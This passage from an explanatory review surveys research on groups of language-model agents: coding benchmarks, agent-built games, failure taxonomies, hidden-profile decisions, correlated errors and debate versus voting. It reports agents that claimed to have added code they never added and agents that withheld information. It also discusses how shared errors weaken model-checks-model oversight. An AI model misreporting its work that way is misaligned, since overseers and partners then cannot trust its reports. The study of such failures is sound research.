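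Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but the messages made no significant difference to success. They did reduce *merge conflicts*, which occur when both agents change the same block of lines and the version-control program Git can't combine the changes automatically. With GPT-5, a plain Git merge succeeded in 14% of tasks without messages and 20% with them. When a plain merge failed, the researchers tried keeping both agents' lines, and then had a small model resolve the conflict. After these repairs, the success rate was 28% with or without messages, because the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that software could fix.

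Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where to edit from what to build. In one task, two agents extended a function that groups items, such as users by city. One had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words and settled which lines each would edit. But they never confirmed whether the case option should be on or off by default, and their code handled this inconsistently.

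The instructions may have contributed to this. They required agents to give exact line ranges and included repeated warnings about merge conflicts, but little about agreeing on how the features should behave.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

- *Wrong expectations of the partner* (42%). One agent explains clearly what it is doing, and the other carries on as if that work did not exist.
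- *Broken commitments* (32%). One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code had no such check. Its partner had no way to look.
- *Poor communication* (26%). One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

These percentages are rough, because they come from only 50 runs and the sorting took a good deal of judgement. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the wrong expectations by teaching models to doubt claims they can't check, such as a partner's report about a separate copy of the code. They didn't test this explanation.

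### What newer models score

In May 2026, the benchmark's developers tested the newer GPT-5.5. ProKil, a contributor to the project, ran 50 of the tasks for the *team-harness ablation report (flash, codex/gpt-5.5)* (2026). The CooperBench project (2026) then ran three of the four settings on the full set.

| Setting | 50 tasks | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | – |
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
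| Two agents, messages and a shared Git repository | 56% | 51% |
| Team lead and member, shared files and task list | 62% | 61% |

Two GPT-5.5 agents that could only exchange messages did about half as well as one agent. They improved greatly once they could see each other's code. With a shared repository, equal peers did better than a single agent in one column of the results and worse in the other. The team with a lead did better than a single agent in both.

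In the team, the lead combines both features into one working copy before submitting. When ProKil removed the shared files but kept the lead, successes fell from 31 to 15 of 50. Without the task list, they fell to 20. The team was slower than a single agent, though, with a median task time of 4 minutes 23 seconds compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds, because the lead typically worked for another two minutes after the member had finished.

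In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks because they judged them to be broken. On the other 469, their system of two equal agents succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 59% for equal peers in earlier results and 74% for a team with a lead. Faulty tasks make the original success rates uncertain but cast less doubt on the gap between one agent and two, because single agents and pairs attempted the same tasks.

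In Relic, agents propose rules when problems recur, and software enforces the rules the group adopts. A rule might require a review and fresh tests whenever someone changes how two parts of a program connect. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the benchmark's standard pairs solved 13, a single agent solved 26, and a pair using Relic solved 28. With the rules, the pair no longer did worse than a single agent, but a difference of two tasks doesn't show that two agents are better than one.

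### Games built by up to 80 agents

The benchmark assigns each agent its feature. In another experiment from its August study, Anthropic left agents to organise a larger project themselves. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The agents shared a forum, as in the search for security flaws, and also a code repository.

Anthropic tested five models with three kinds of prompt. One just told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, art direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and all the games the agents made were bad. The games didn't run at human speed, and players would have struggled to understand the interfaces.

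The models did differ in how their agents worked together, which Anthropic measured in two ways. An agent opens a *pull request* to add its changes to the main version of the program. One measure, the *merge rate*, is the share of these requests that had entered the main version by the end of the run.

*Code sharing* measures how much an agent works in files that others also write. If an agent wrote a fraction p of a file, others wrote 1 − p. The agent's score is the average of 1 − p over all files, weighted by p:

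code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p.

An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another scores (0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.2, or about 0.13. An agent that wrote 10% of each of several files scores 0.9. The group's score is the median of its agents' scores.

Three patterns emerged:

| Models | Merge rate | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Low, and falling steeply in larger groups | Agents worked in the same files |
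| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | High | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | High | Higher than the other newer models |

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts because most agents kept to their own files, but those agents also didn't improve or repair what the others had written. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still merged most of their changes.

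It is less clear that Sonnet 5's way of working is better. Low code sharing can mean agents ignored each other or divided the program well. If one agent writes the map and another writes the combat system to an agreed plan, their code sharing may be zero. A high merge rate shows only that the changes entered the main version, and those changes may have made the game worse. Since every group produced a poor game, we can't tell from the experiment which pattern leads to better software.

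Some collisions happened because the agents were similar. In an early version where all 30 agents started at once, 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

### The MAST taxonomy

An earlier attempt to list such failures looked well beyond coding. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 *traces*, or full records of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts studied 150 of them and identified 14 kinds of failure, which form the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). A language model then labelled traces on a larger scale. The taxonomy has three classes:

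- *System design issues* include agents that disobey their task or role, repeat steps or don't know when to stop. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, the agent playing the chief product officer ended a discussion without the agent playing the chief executive.
- *Inter-agent misalignment* includes agents that ignore one another's input, withhold information or fail to ask for clarification. In one trace, an agent that operated a phone app did not pass on the format that a username needed.
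- *Task verification* failures include stopping too early and approving wrong results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces a later case in a forecasting task, where agents worked in sequence. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

The study covers models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so its failure rates are out of date. Its failure classes are still used, and later work supports its emphasis on verification. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other fault. It occurred in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For the weaker GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Because half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained this fault,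 finding it in a failed run doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

MAST describes what goes wrong in groups of agents, but working in a group doesn't always cause these failures, since a single agent can also disobey instructions or stop too early. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the agents in the original systems shared a coordinating program and a workspace. Some of MAST's failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. But new failures appear, for example when no agent discovers that another agent has an ability the task requires.

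Cemri and colleagues also found that changing one system's workflow raised its success rate by 9.4%. This was a useful gain, but many failures remained.

### A better partner or a better division of work

Researchers disagree about what would fix these failures. The coding benchmark's researchers think agents lack social intelligence and will need training in collaboration because better prompts won't be enough, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) instead treats coordination as a scheduling problem. Before work starts, a planner assigns separate parts of the code to agents that will work at the same time. If one agent will change something that another relies on, the planner has that change merged first.

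Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both views in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They gave pairs of agents compatible requests from separate developers. Some pairs had to change the same code in ways that no simple merge could combine, while others wrote separate parts that had to connect. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8.

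| How the agents worked | Same code | Connected parts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and the partner's request | 56% | 83% |

Taking turns recovered most of the loss and used about as many tokens as working at the same time. The second agent could read its partner's finished code instead of having to predict it. However, it had to wait, and a queue of hundreds of agents would be impractical.

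Agents also did much better when they had the partner's request word for word, but their instructions also told them to solve both requests together, so each agent could write both features itself. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that they had lacked only information. On the same-code tasks, the pair used 2.7 times as many tokens as one agent, so duplicated work may explain some of the gain.

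A better division of work or better tools would be enough to fix many of the failures in these studies. Agents can avoid choosing the same name by claiming names from a list, and shared files let an agent check whether its partner has kept a promise. Mismatched connections between parts are harder to fix. In 53% of the failures on connected parts, the agents' work merged without a conflict but didn't match on a name, the inputs a function takes or the form of the data. A planner can settle such details in advance only if it knows which ones will matter.

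Written agreements also work better when software enforces them. When Du and colleagues gave new agents no rules from an earlier team, the agents' programs behaved correctly in 25% of tests. The figure rose to 35% when the agents could read the earlier team's rules and to 41% when software also enforced those rules.

The clearest evidence that agents need to understand their partners better comes from agents that took turns. When Mediratta and colleagues also showed them the history of earlier edits, the share of hand-offs in which an agent overwrote its partner's work rose from 15% to 30%. In the transcripts, agents appear to have compared those edits with their own request and mistaken them for failed attempts at it. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it.

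## Whether agents can combine what each of them knows

Agents that write code together usually know that their partner has a different request. In a group decision, agents may not know that the others have different facts, so they have no obvious reason to ask. Psychologists study this situation with the *hidden profile*, a task in which the facts known to everyone favour the wrong option and the facts known to only one member each favour the right one.

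### An answer split four ways

The table condenses a hidden profile from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025). Four agents must choose one of three destinations in an emergency, and the right choice is North Hill.

| Fact | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West City has hotels with supplies, across a bridge | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
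| East Town has shelter and volunteers, through a tunnel | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| North Hill has a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks the trails but not the driveway | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The river is just below the bridge | ✓ | | | |
| A dam upstream will release water in a minute | | ✓ | | |
| A supply truck was heading to the tunnel | | | ✓ | |
| A massive fire blocks the supply truck | | | | ✓ |

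North Hill looks like the worst option if an agent considers only the shared facts. The river level isn't alarming until someone mentions the dam, and the fire matters only to an agent that knows where the truck was going. The bridge and the tunnel are both out of use, so the driveway to North Hill is the only route.

In the original experiment, Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each student read all of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his good ones, 18% did. Each group still had all the facts between its members, and the students knew their information might differ.

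Stasser and Titus's explanation is that a group is more likely to discuss a fact when more of its members know it. If each of four members independently mentions a fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, while a fact only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which widens the gap.

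### How groups of models score

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles, and ran 15 models on it in groups of three or four. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67% in groups and 98% as a single agent with all the facts. Discussion did not improve GPT-5 nano's accuracy.

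GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks. The researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% with only their own share of the facts. The low group score therefore comes from problems selected to mislead, and groups should go wrong less often on ordinary decisions. People find such problems hard too. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5% and GPT-4.1's from 0.8% to 23.3%. GPT-4.1 did better than people, however, when it had all the facts.

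Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude models in 2026. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 gave the right option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly close to 100% of the time. Most models' groups therefore did worse than a group that united behind an option at random, which would be right half the time.

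Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence. But Li and colleagues found that neither size nor solo accuracy reliably predicted how well a group would do among their 15 older models. The result for Mythos 5 shows that a strong model can largely overcome the problem, but the other Claude models could also solve the task alone.

### Four ways to lose a fact

A decisive fact can fail to influence a group because the agent that has it never sends it, because it gets lost in the message, because the recipient doesn't believe it, or because the recipient believes it and still chooses wrongly. The group's final score looks the same in each case.

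Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate some of these causes. They record which facts reach the deciding agent and compare it with another copy of the same model that is given all the private facts. Their tasks come from known probabilities, so they can also calculate the best possible prediction. If the deciding agent received every necessary fact and still predicted poorly, it must have used the facts badly.

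Agents sometimes fail to combine what they know because one doesn't send what the other needs. In one task from the same study, an agent has an error code and its partner has a manual with a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. With messages limited to 64 tokens in total, pairs were right in 74 of 100 cases when the partner had to send entries without knowing the code, and in all 100 when the first agent sent the code before the partner replied. When a more compact format let the whole manual fit, sending the code first brought no advantage. The small model Gemma-4-E4B left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, so its partner still didn't know which entry to send.

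In hidden profiles, the main problem also seems to be that agents don't share their facts. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round of 18 HiddenBench tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) studied discussions without such a rule between copies of the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and found that only 1.7% of private facts appeared in full. Their search matched exact wording, so it missed paraphrases, but another result also suggests that the agents left out important facts. A fresh copy of the model was right 26% of the time after reading the whole discussion, compared with 36% with no notes and 90% with all the facts.

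Information can be lost when an agent sends a conclusion instead of its evidence. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, another knows which one arrived, and all four combinations are equally likely. As in the two-bit game, neither fact alone helps determine whether the connectors match. Both agents therefore correctly report a 50% chance of a match, and their reports contain no information about either connector.

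Chu and Shen measure this loss as

Δ = I(Y; U | S, P),

where Y is the outcome, U the private facts, S the shared information and P the agents' exact probabilities. Δ is the information about Y that someone with S and P would still gain from the facts. For the connectors it is one full bit. In a larger version with capacities and temperatures, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and sending the facts gave it in all 60. Both Qwen models had calculated their probabilities perfectly, so the format caused their errors.

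Probabilities are enough when the agents' evidence is independent once the answer and the shared information are fixed. If the shared information gives odds O_S and agent i's total evidence gives odds Oᵢ, the combined odds are

O = O_S × (O₁/O_S) × … × (Oₙ/O_S).

Dividing by O_S prevents the group from counting the shared evidence n times. For example, suppose a shared inspection makes a fault 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1), and three agents each have a private sensor that is 70% reliable. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports about 90%. Averaging the reports would leave the answer at 90%, but the correct combined probability is 98%.

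Imel and colleagues gave a model every fact and tagged each one with the agents who had stated it. On hidden-profile tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 73% of the time with the tags and 97% without them. It apparently gave more weight to facts that several agents had stated, even though the researchers had given those facts to everyone. Counting sources makes sense when the sources made their observations independently. Removing the tags made the small model Qwen2.5-7B less accurate on tasks where the widely held facts were the useful ones.

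An agent can receive all the information it needs and still fail to use it. Chu and Shen also sent a manual with 1,024 entries in compressed form. Qwen3.5-27B received the complete table but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With eight times as much room for reasoning, it answered all 25. So a shorter message can reduce communication but require more reasoning from the recipient.

### Rules for a discussion

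If agents mostly fail to send what they know, the simplest remedy is to tell them to share it. On three HiddenBench tasks, this instruction brought GPT-4.1's accuracy to 47%, short of the 73% it reached with full information. More conversation was less useful, with accuracy peaking at 23% after 15 rounds and falling to 13% after 20.

Agents did much better with a fixed procedure. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 4% to 80% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 73% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks are small, though, with an average of one private fact per agent and about four shared ones, so an agent that names a few facts is quite likely to include the private one. An agent with a thousand pages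 of records would need to know what to look for. *Consilience* (2026) treats this as a control problem and proposes that the system decide when to seek missing evidence, challenge a conclusion or end the discussion.

Meeting scheduling is easier to organise because each agent knows that the others have private calendars. In MASBench, Chu and colleagues compared free conversation with two additions. *Memory* keeps a structured record of an agent's free times and of the slots that the group has proposed or rejected. The *protocol* has the group search broadly, then make specific proposals, then vote. The table shows the percentage of 200 tasks in which five agents found a time that suited everyone.

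| Model | Free conversation | Memory | Memory and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1 | 2 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 38 | 63 |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5 | 40 | 63.5 |

Memory helped GPT-5 nano only when combined with the protocol. For the other models, some of the gain comes from having the calendar in a more convenient form, but Chu and colleagues found that keeping a record between rounds helped even without this. With every model, the complete system did better than CAMEL and AgentVerse, two general-purpose frameworks for groups of agents.

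When the evidence for a question was split between two agents, a protocol with separate message types for requests, evidence and answers raised scores only modestly but cut the length of the messages by 45% to 73%. In the resource-collecting game, agents that first decided whether they needed to send a message and then chose a recipient did better than agents that wrote to a random teammate.

A rule that works for hidden profiles can fail in other cases. Imel and colleagues tested a note-taker that keeps the facts the fewest agents have mentioned. It led to the right choice at least 90% of the time when the private facts were useful, but only 18% to 40% of the time when they were misleading. With the two small open models, it did no better on average across all cases than keeping facts at random. This weakness can't show up on HiddenBench because private facts always favour the right answer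 there.

### Joint plans

Choosing one of three options requires little calculation once agents have shared the facts. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 180 harder tasks, in which they had to plan a menu or assign jobs to team members. Each agent saw only some of the ingredients, preferences or resources. A score of 100 means the best plan possible with full information, and an invalid plan scores zero.

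When the menu information was numerical, GPT-5.1 scored 96 in a group and 97 as a single agent with all the information. When guests' preferences came as partial descriptions in ordinary language, the group scored 56 and the single agent 91. The group produced a valid menu in only 60% of these tasks, but its valid menus averaged about 93. Most of the loss therefore came from menus that broke a constraint or from agents failing to agree, and very little came from valid menus that suited the guests poorly.

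For the job assignments, Wang and colleagues added a condition in which the agents discussed the plan after all of them had received full information. These are the scores without mathematical tools:

| Model | Group, partial information | One agent, full information | Group, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 59 | 80 |
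| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 | 41 | 55 |

All four models did best with both full information and discussion. With GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1 mini, discussion even made up for the missing information, and in the transcripts agents correct one another's mistakes. But the single agent decided in one round, so some of the benefit may come from having another chance to check the plan, which a single agent could also be given.

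Agents also did not fully follow good advice. In the job assignments, GPT-5.1 could use a solver that computed the best plan from the agents' estimates. The solver's last plan would have scored 97 on average, but the agents never adopted it exactly and scored 76.

### Two halves of a map

Agents need a common way to describe a maze if they are to solve it together. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 6-by-6 mazes. Two agents each saw a map with about half the cells hidden, and they had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received both half-maps. The score is the share of the shortest route that the agents covered, so a pair that stopped two steps from the end of an eight-step route would score 0.75.

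Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. In one failed exchange, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as (row, column), and its partner read them as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the mismatch.

Pairs of unequal models usually did worse than two copies of the stronger one, and their scores depended on which model spoke first. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88, and two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. A mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke first, it defined its coordinates, described its whole map and asked for the missing cells, but when it spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's looser style and plan one step at a time.

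A strong model can help a weaker pair just by writing the first message. Davidson and colleagues had o3 open a conversation with GPT-4.1 mini, then replaced o3 with a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini. This pair scored substantially higher than two copies of GPT-4.1 mini usually did. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have given away the solution. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the weaker agents had already talked.

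### One liar among four scouts

An agent in a hidden profile should often listen to a single source that contradicts the apparent consensus. Anthropic also tested the opposite case, where the single source is lying. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. The listener wasn't told that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could catch the lies by comparing them. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to as low as 62%.

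Making an agent more suspicious of everyone would help it with the liar but hurt it in the hidden profile. Suppose the shared facts make option A 80% likely to be best, and one agent reports a private fact that would prove B is best. If the listener thinks the report is true with probability t, and otherwise goes by the shared facts, it gives B a probability of

t + 0.2(1 − t).

The listener should switch to B if t is above 0.375. At t = 0.9, it gives B a 92% probability and switches. If training lowers t to 0.3 for every source, it gives B a 44% probability and stays with A. The listener would then resist liars but also ignore an honest agent that has the decisive fact.

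A listener can avoid this trade-off between receptiveness and caution by judging each source separately. If two scouts contradict a third, the listener has a reason to distrust the third. In a hidden profile, the other agents don't mention the private fact because they don't have it, so their silence doesn't contradict it. Anthropic compares this with human institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so receptiveness and caution can improve together.

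Changing an agent's general attitude can help one model and hurt another. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to oppose the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy on three hidden profiles rose from 23% to 49%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%, because its agents had already been sharing their facts well.

### Choosing whom to ask

To judge sources separately, an agent must also find out how good each one is. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent passed 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent didn't know these rates, but it saw a running record of each peer's results.

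Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many of the 30 runs they chose the worse one. Early results don't reliably show which peer is better. After each peer has answered one question, there is a 20% chance that only the worse one was right and a 50% chance of a tie. The peers are so close in ability that even a careful agent would sometimes prefer the worse one after 50 questions. The agents' mistake was to stop checking, and as a result they got about one fewer correct answer for every ten questions they gave to the worse peer.

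A standard algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound, avoids this by adding a bonus to each peer's record, with larger bonuses for peers it has tried less. It therefore returns to neglected peers until it has better evidence. In the same test, it chose the better peer most of the time. Choi and colleagues adapted the idea to groups in which every agent chooses whom to consult, and the agents' answers improved. When they instead gave the agents the same information as the algorithm and prompted them to balance trying new peers against using the best one so far, the agents often did worse than if they had picked peers at random.

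## Whether errors cancel out or spread

An agent that can't tell which of its peers is best can ask several and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The *Condorcet jury theorem* of 1785 generalises this. If voters choose between two options, err independently and are each right with the same probability above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

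Now suppose that half the time all three agents share one draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. The majority is then right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8% of the time. Adding agents can reduce errors only in the independent half. In the other half the group is wrong 20% of the time, like a single agent, so its overall error rate can't fall below 10%, however many agents vote.

Anchan and Sen write this floor as ρε, where ε is one agent's error rate and ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors (0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide). Here the floor is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If one agent could cut its error rate to 8% by thinking longer, it would beat any number of these voters. Anchan and Sen credit Krishna Ladha with extending the jury theorem to correlated votes. In Ladha's version, a majority can still do better than one voter if the average correlation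 is low enough, as it is here.

The correlation between pairs of agents' errors doesn't fully determine how well a vote works. For example, two groups of three agents can both have agents that are right half the time, with uncorrelated errors between any two, but differ in how often the majority is right. In the first group, all three agents are right on a quarter of the questions, and only one is right on each of the rest. In the second, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and only one is wrong on each of the rest. If the agents in each group are the odd one out equally often, the majority is right 25% of the time in the first group and 75% in the second.

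### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. For a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

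Models from the same company tended to agree more on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, comparing only models of similar accuracy from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Both results come from multiple-choice tests of models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether the trend has continued in newer models.

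We can convert a correlation into a number of *effective votes*. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

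The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time, whereas Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge nearly matched the panel on this dataset and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but to use that judge, a user has to know in advance which one is best. The average judge scored 67.5% on the first dataset, so the vote was 4.5 points better than picking a judge at random.

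Models' numerical estimates also tend to be wrong in the same direction. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, the errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. Thirty answers were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones if they came from one model and 1.65 if they came from different models.

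### When mixing models helps

A developer may have a second model check the first, hoping that it will make different mistakes. The check fails when both models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this *false agreement* happens for a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

of false claims, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%, so choosing more accurate models can help more than choosing models that differ.

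The two correlations in this example, 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of open models. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Using different families reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

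Gorbett and colleagues show that some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models each accept both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they must both be wrong about the same claim. The test misses the shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

A majority vote that includes weaker models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

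Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. In a test of 67 models, every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, which limits any such method to 94.8%. In a group of 15 models, the best one scored 92.3% on a mix of tests, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have scored 96.7%. Programs that tried to predict the best model for each question achieved at most about a tenth of that gain. One of them, GPT-5-mini given a description of every model's strengths, always chose the model that was strongest overall.

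Mixing models helps more when they are about equally good. In that case, Chen found that a mixed group with less correlated errors did better than repeated answers from one model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose such a group without testing the models on the task. They took two models' answers to open-ended prompts unrelated to the task and compressed them together, since texts with similar structure take up less space this way. From 38 models, they selected groups of five that differed most by this measure. In majority votes, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equal ability. They gave only 0.8 more correct answers per 100, because some wrong majorities became votes with no majority.

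### Debate compared with a vote

Agents that discuss a question might find an answer that none of them had at first. In a typical debate, each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and then answers again. After a few rounds, the group votes. A fair test compares this vote with a vote on the first answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that under certain conditions debate doesn't change an agent's average chance of being right. In their model, an agent keeps a weight for each possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

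Suppose that each of five agents starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five first answers are right. An agent's expected belief in the right answer after reading them is therefore

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 60%,

the same as before. In any one debate the belief may rise or fall, but the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

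Debate can make a group's vote less accurate even when it doesn't change how often each agent is right. If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right and their first answers are independent, a vote on those answers is right 68% of the time. If a long debate then brings all five to the same answer and each agent's chance of being right stays at 60%, the vote is right only 60% of the time, because the agents' errors are now fully correlated.

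The proof requires an agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. If that average were 80% in the example, the agent's expected belief would rise to (6 + 4) / 15, or 67%. Choi, Zhu and Li also prove a version for groups of unequal agents, in which a group-wide measure of belief stays constant on average. In both versions, agents count answers but don't evaluate the arguments for them. If a correct proof is more convincing than a wrong one, or if an agent brings new evidence, debate can raise the average belief in the right answer.

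In their experiments, five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests. These are the average scores when every agent could read all the others' answers:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The results behind these averages differ widely by task. On arithmetic, voting among Qwen agents gave the right answer 99% of the time, but after five rounds of debate the group was right only 67% of the time, less often than a single agent. On medical questions, debate was slightly better than voting, and it remained so when agents had roles such as doctor and psychologist (84.2% compared with 82.4%). A gap that small could be due to chance.

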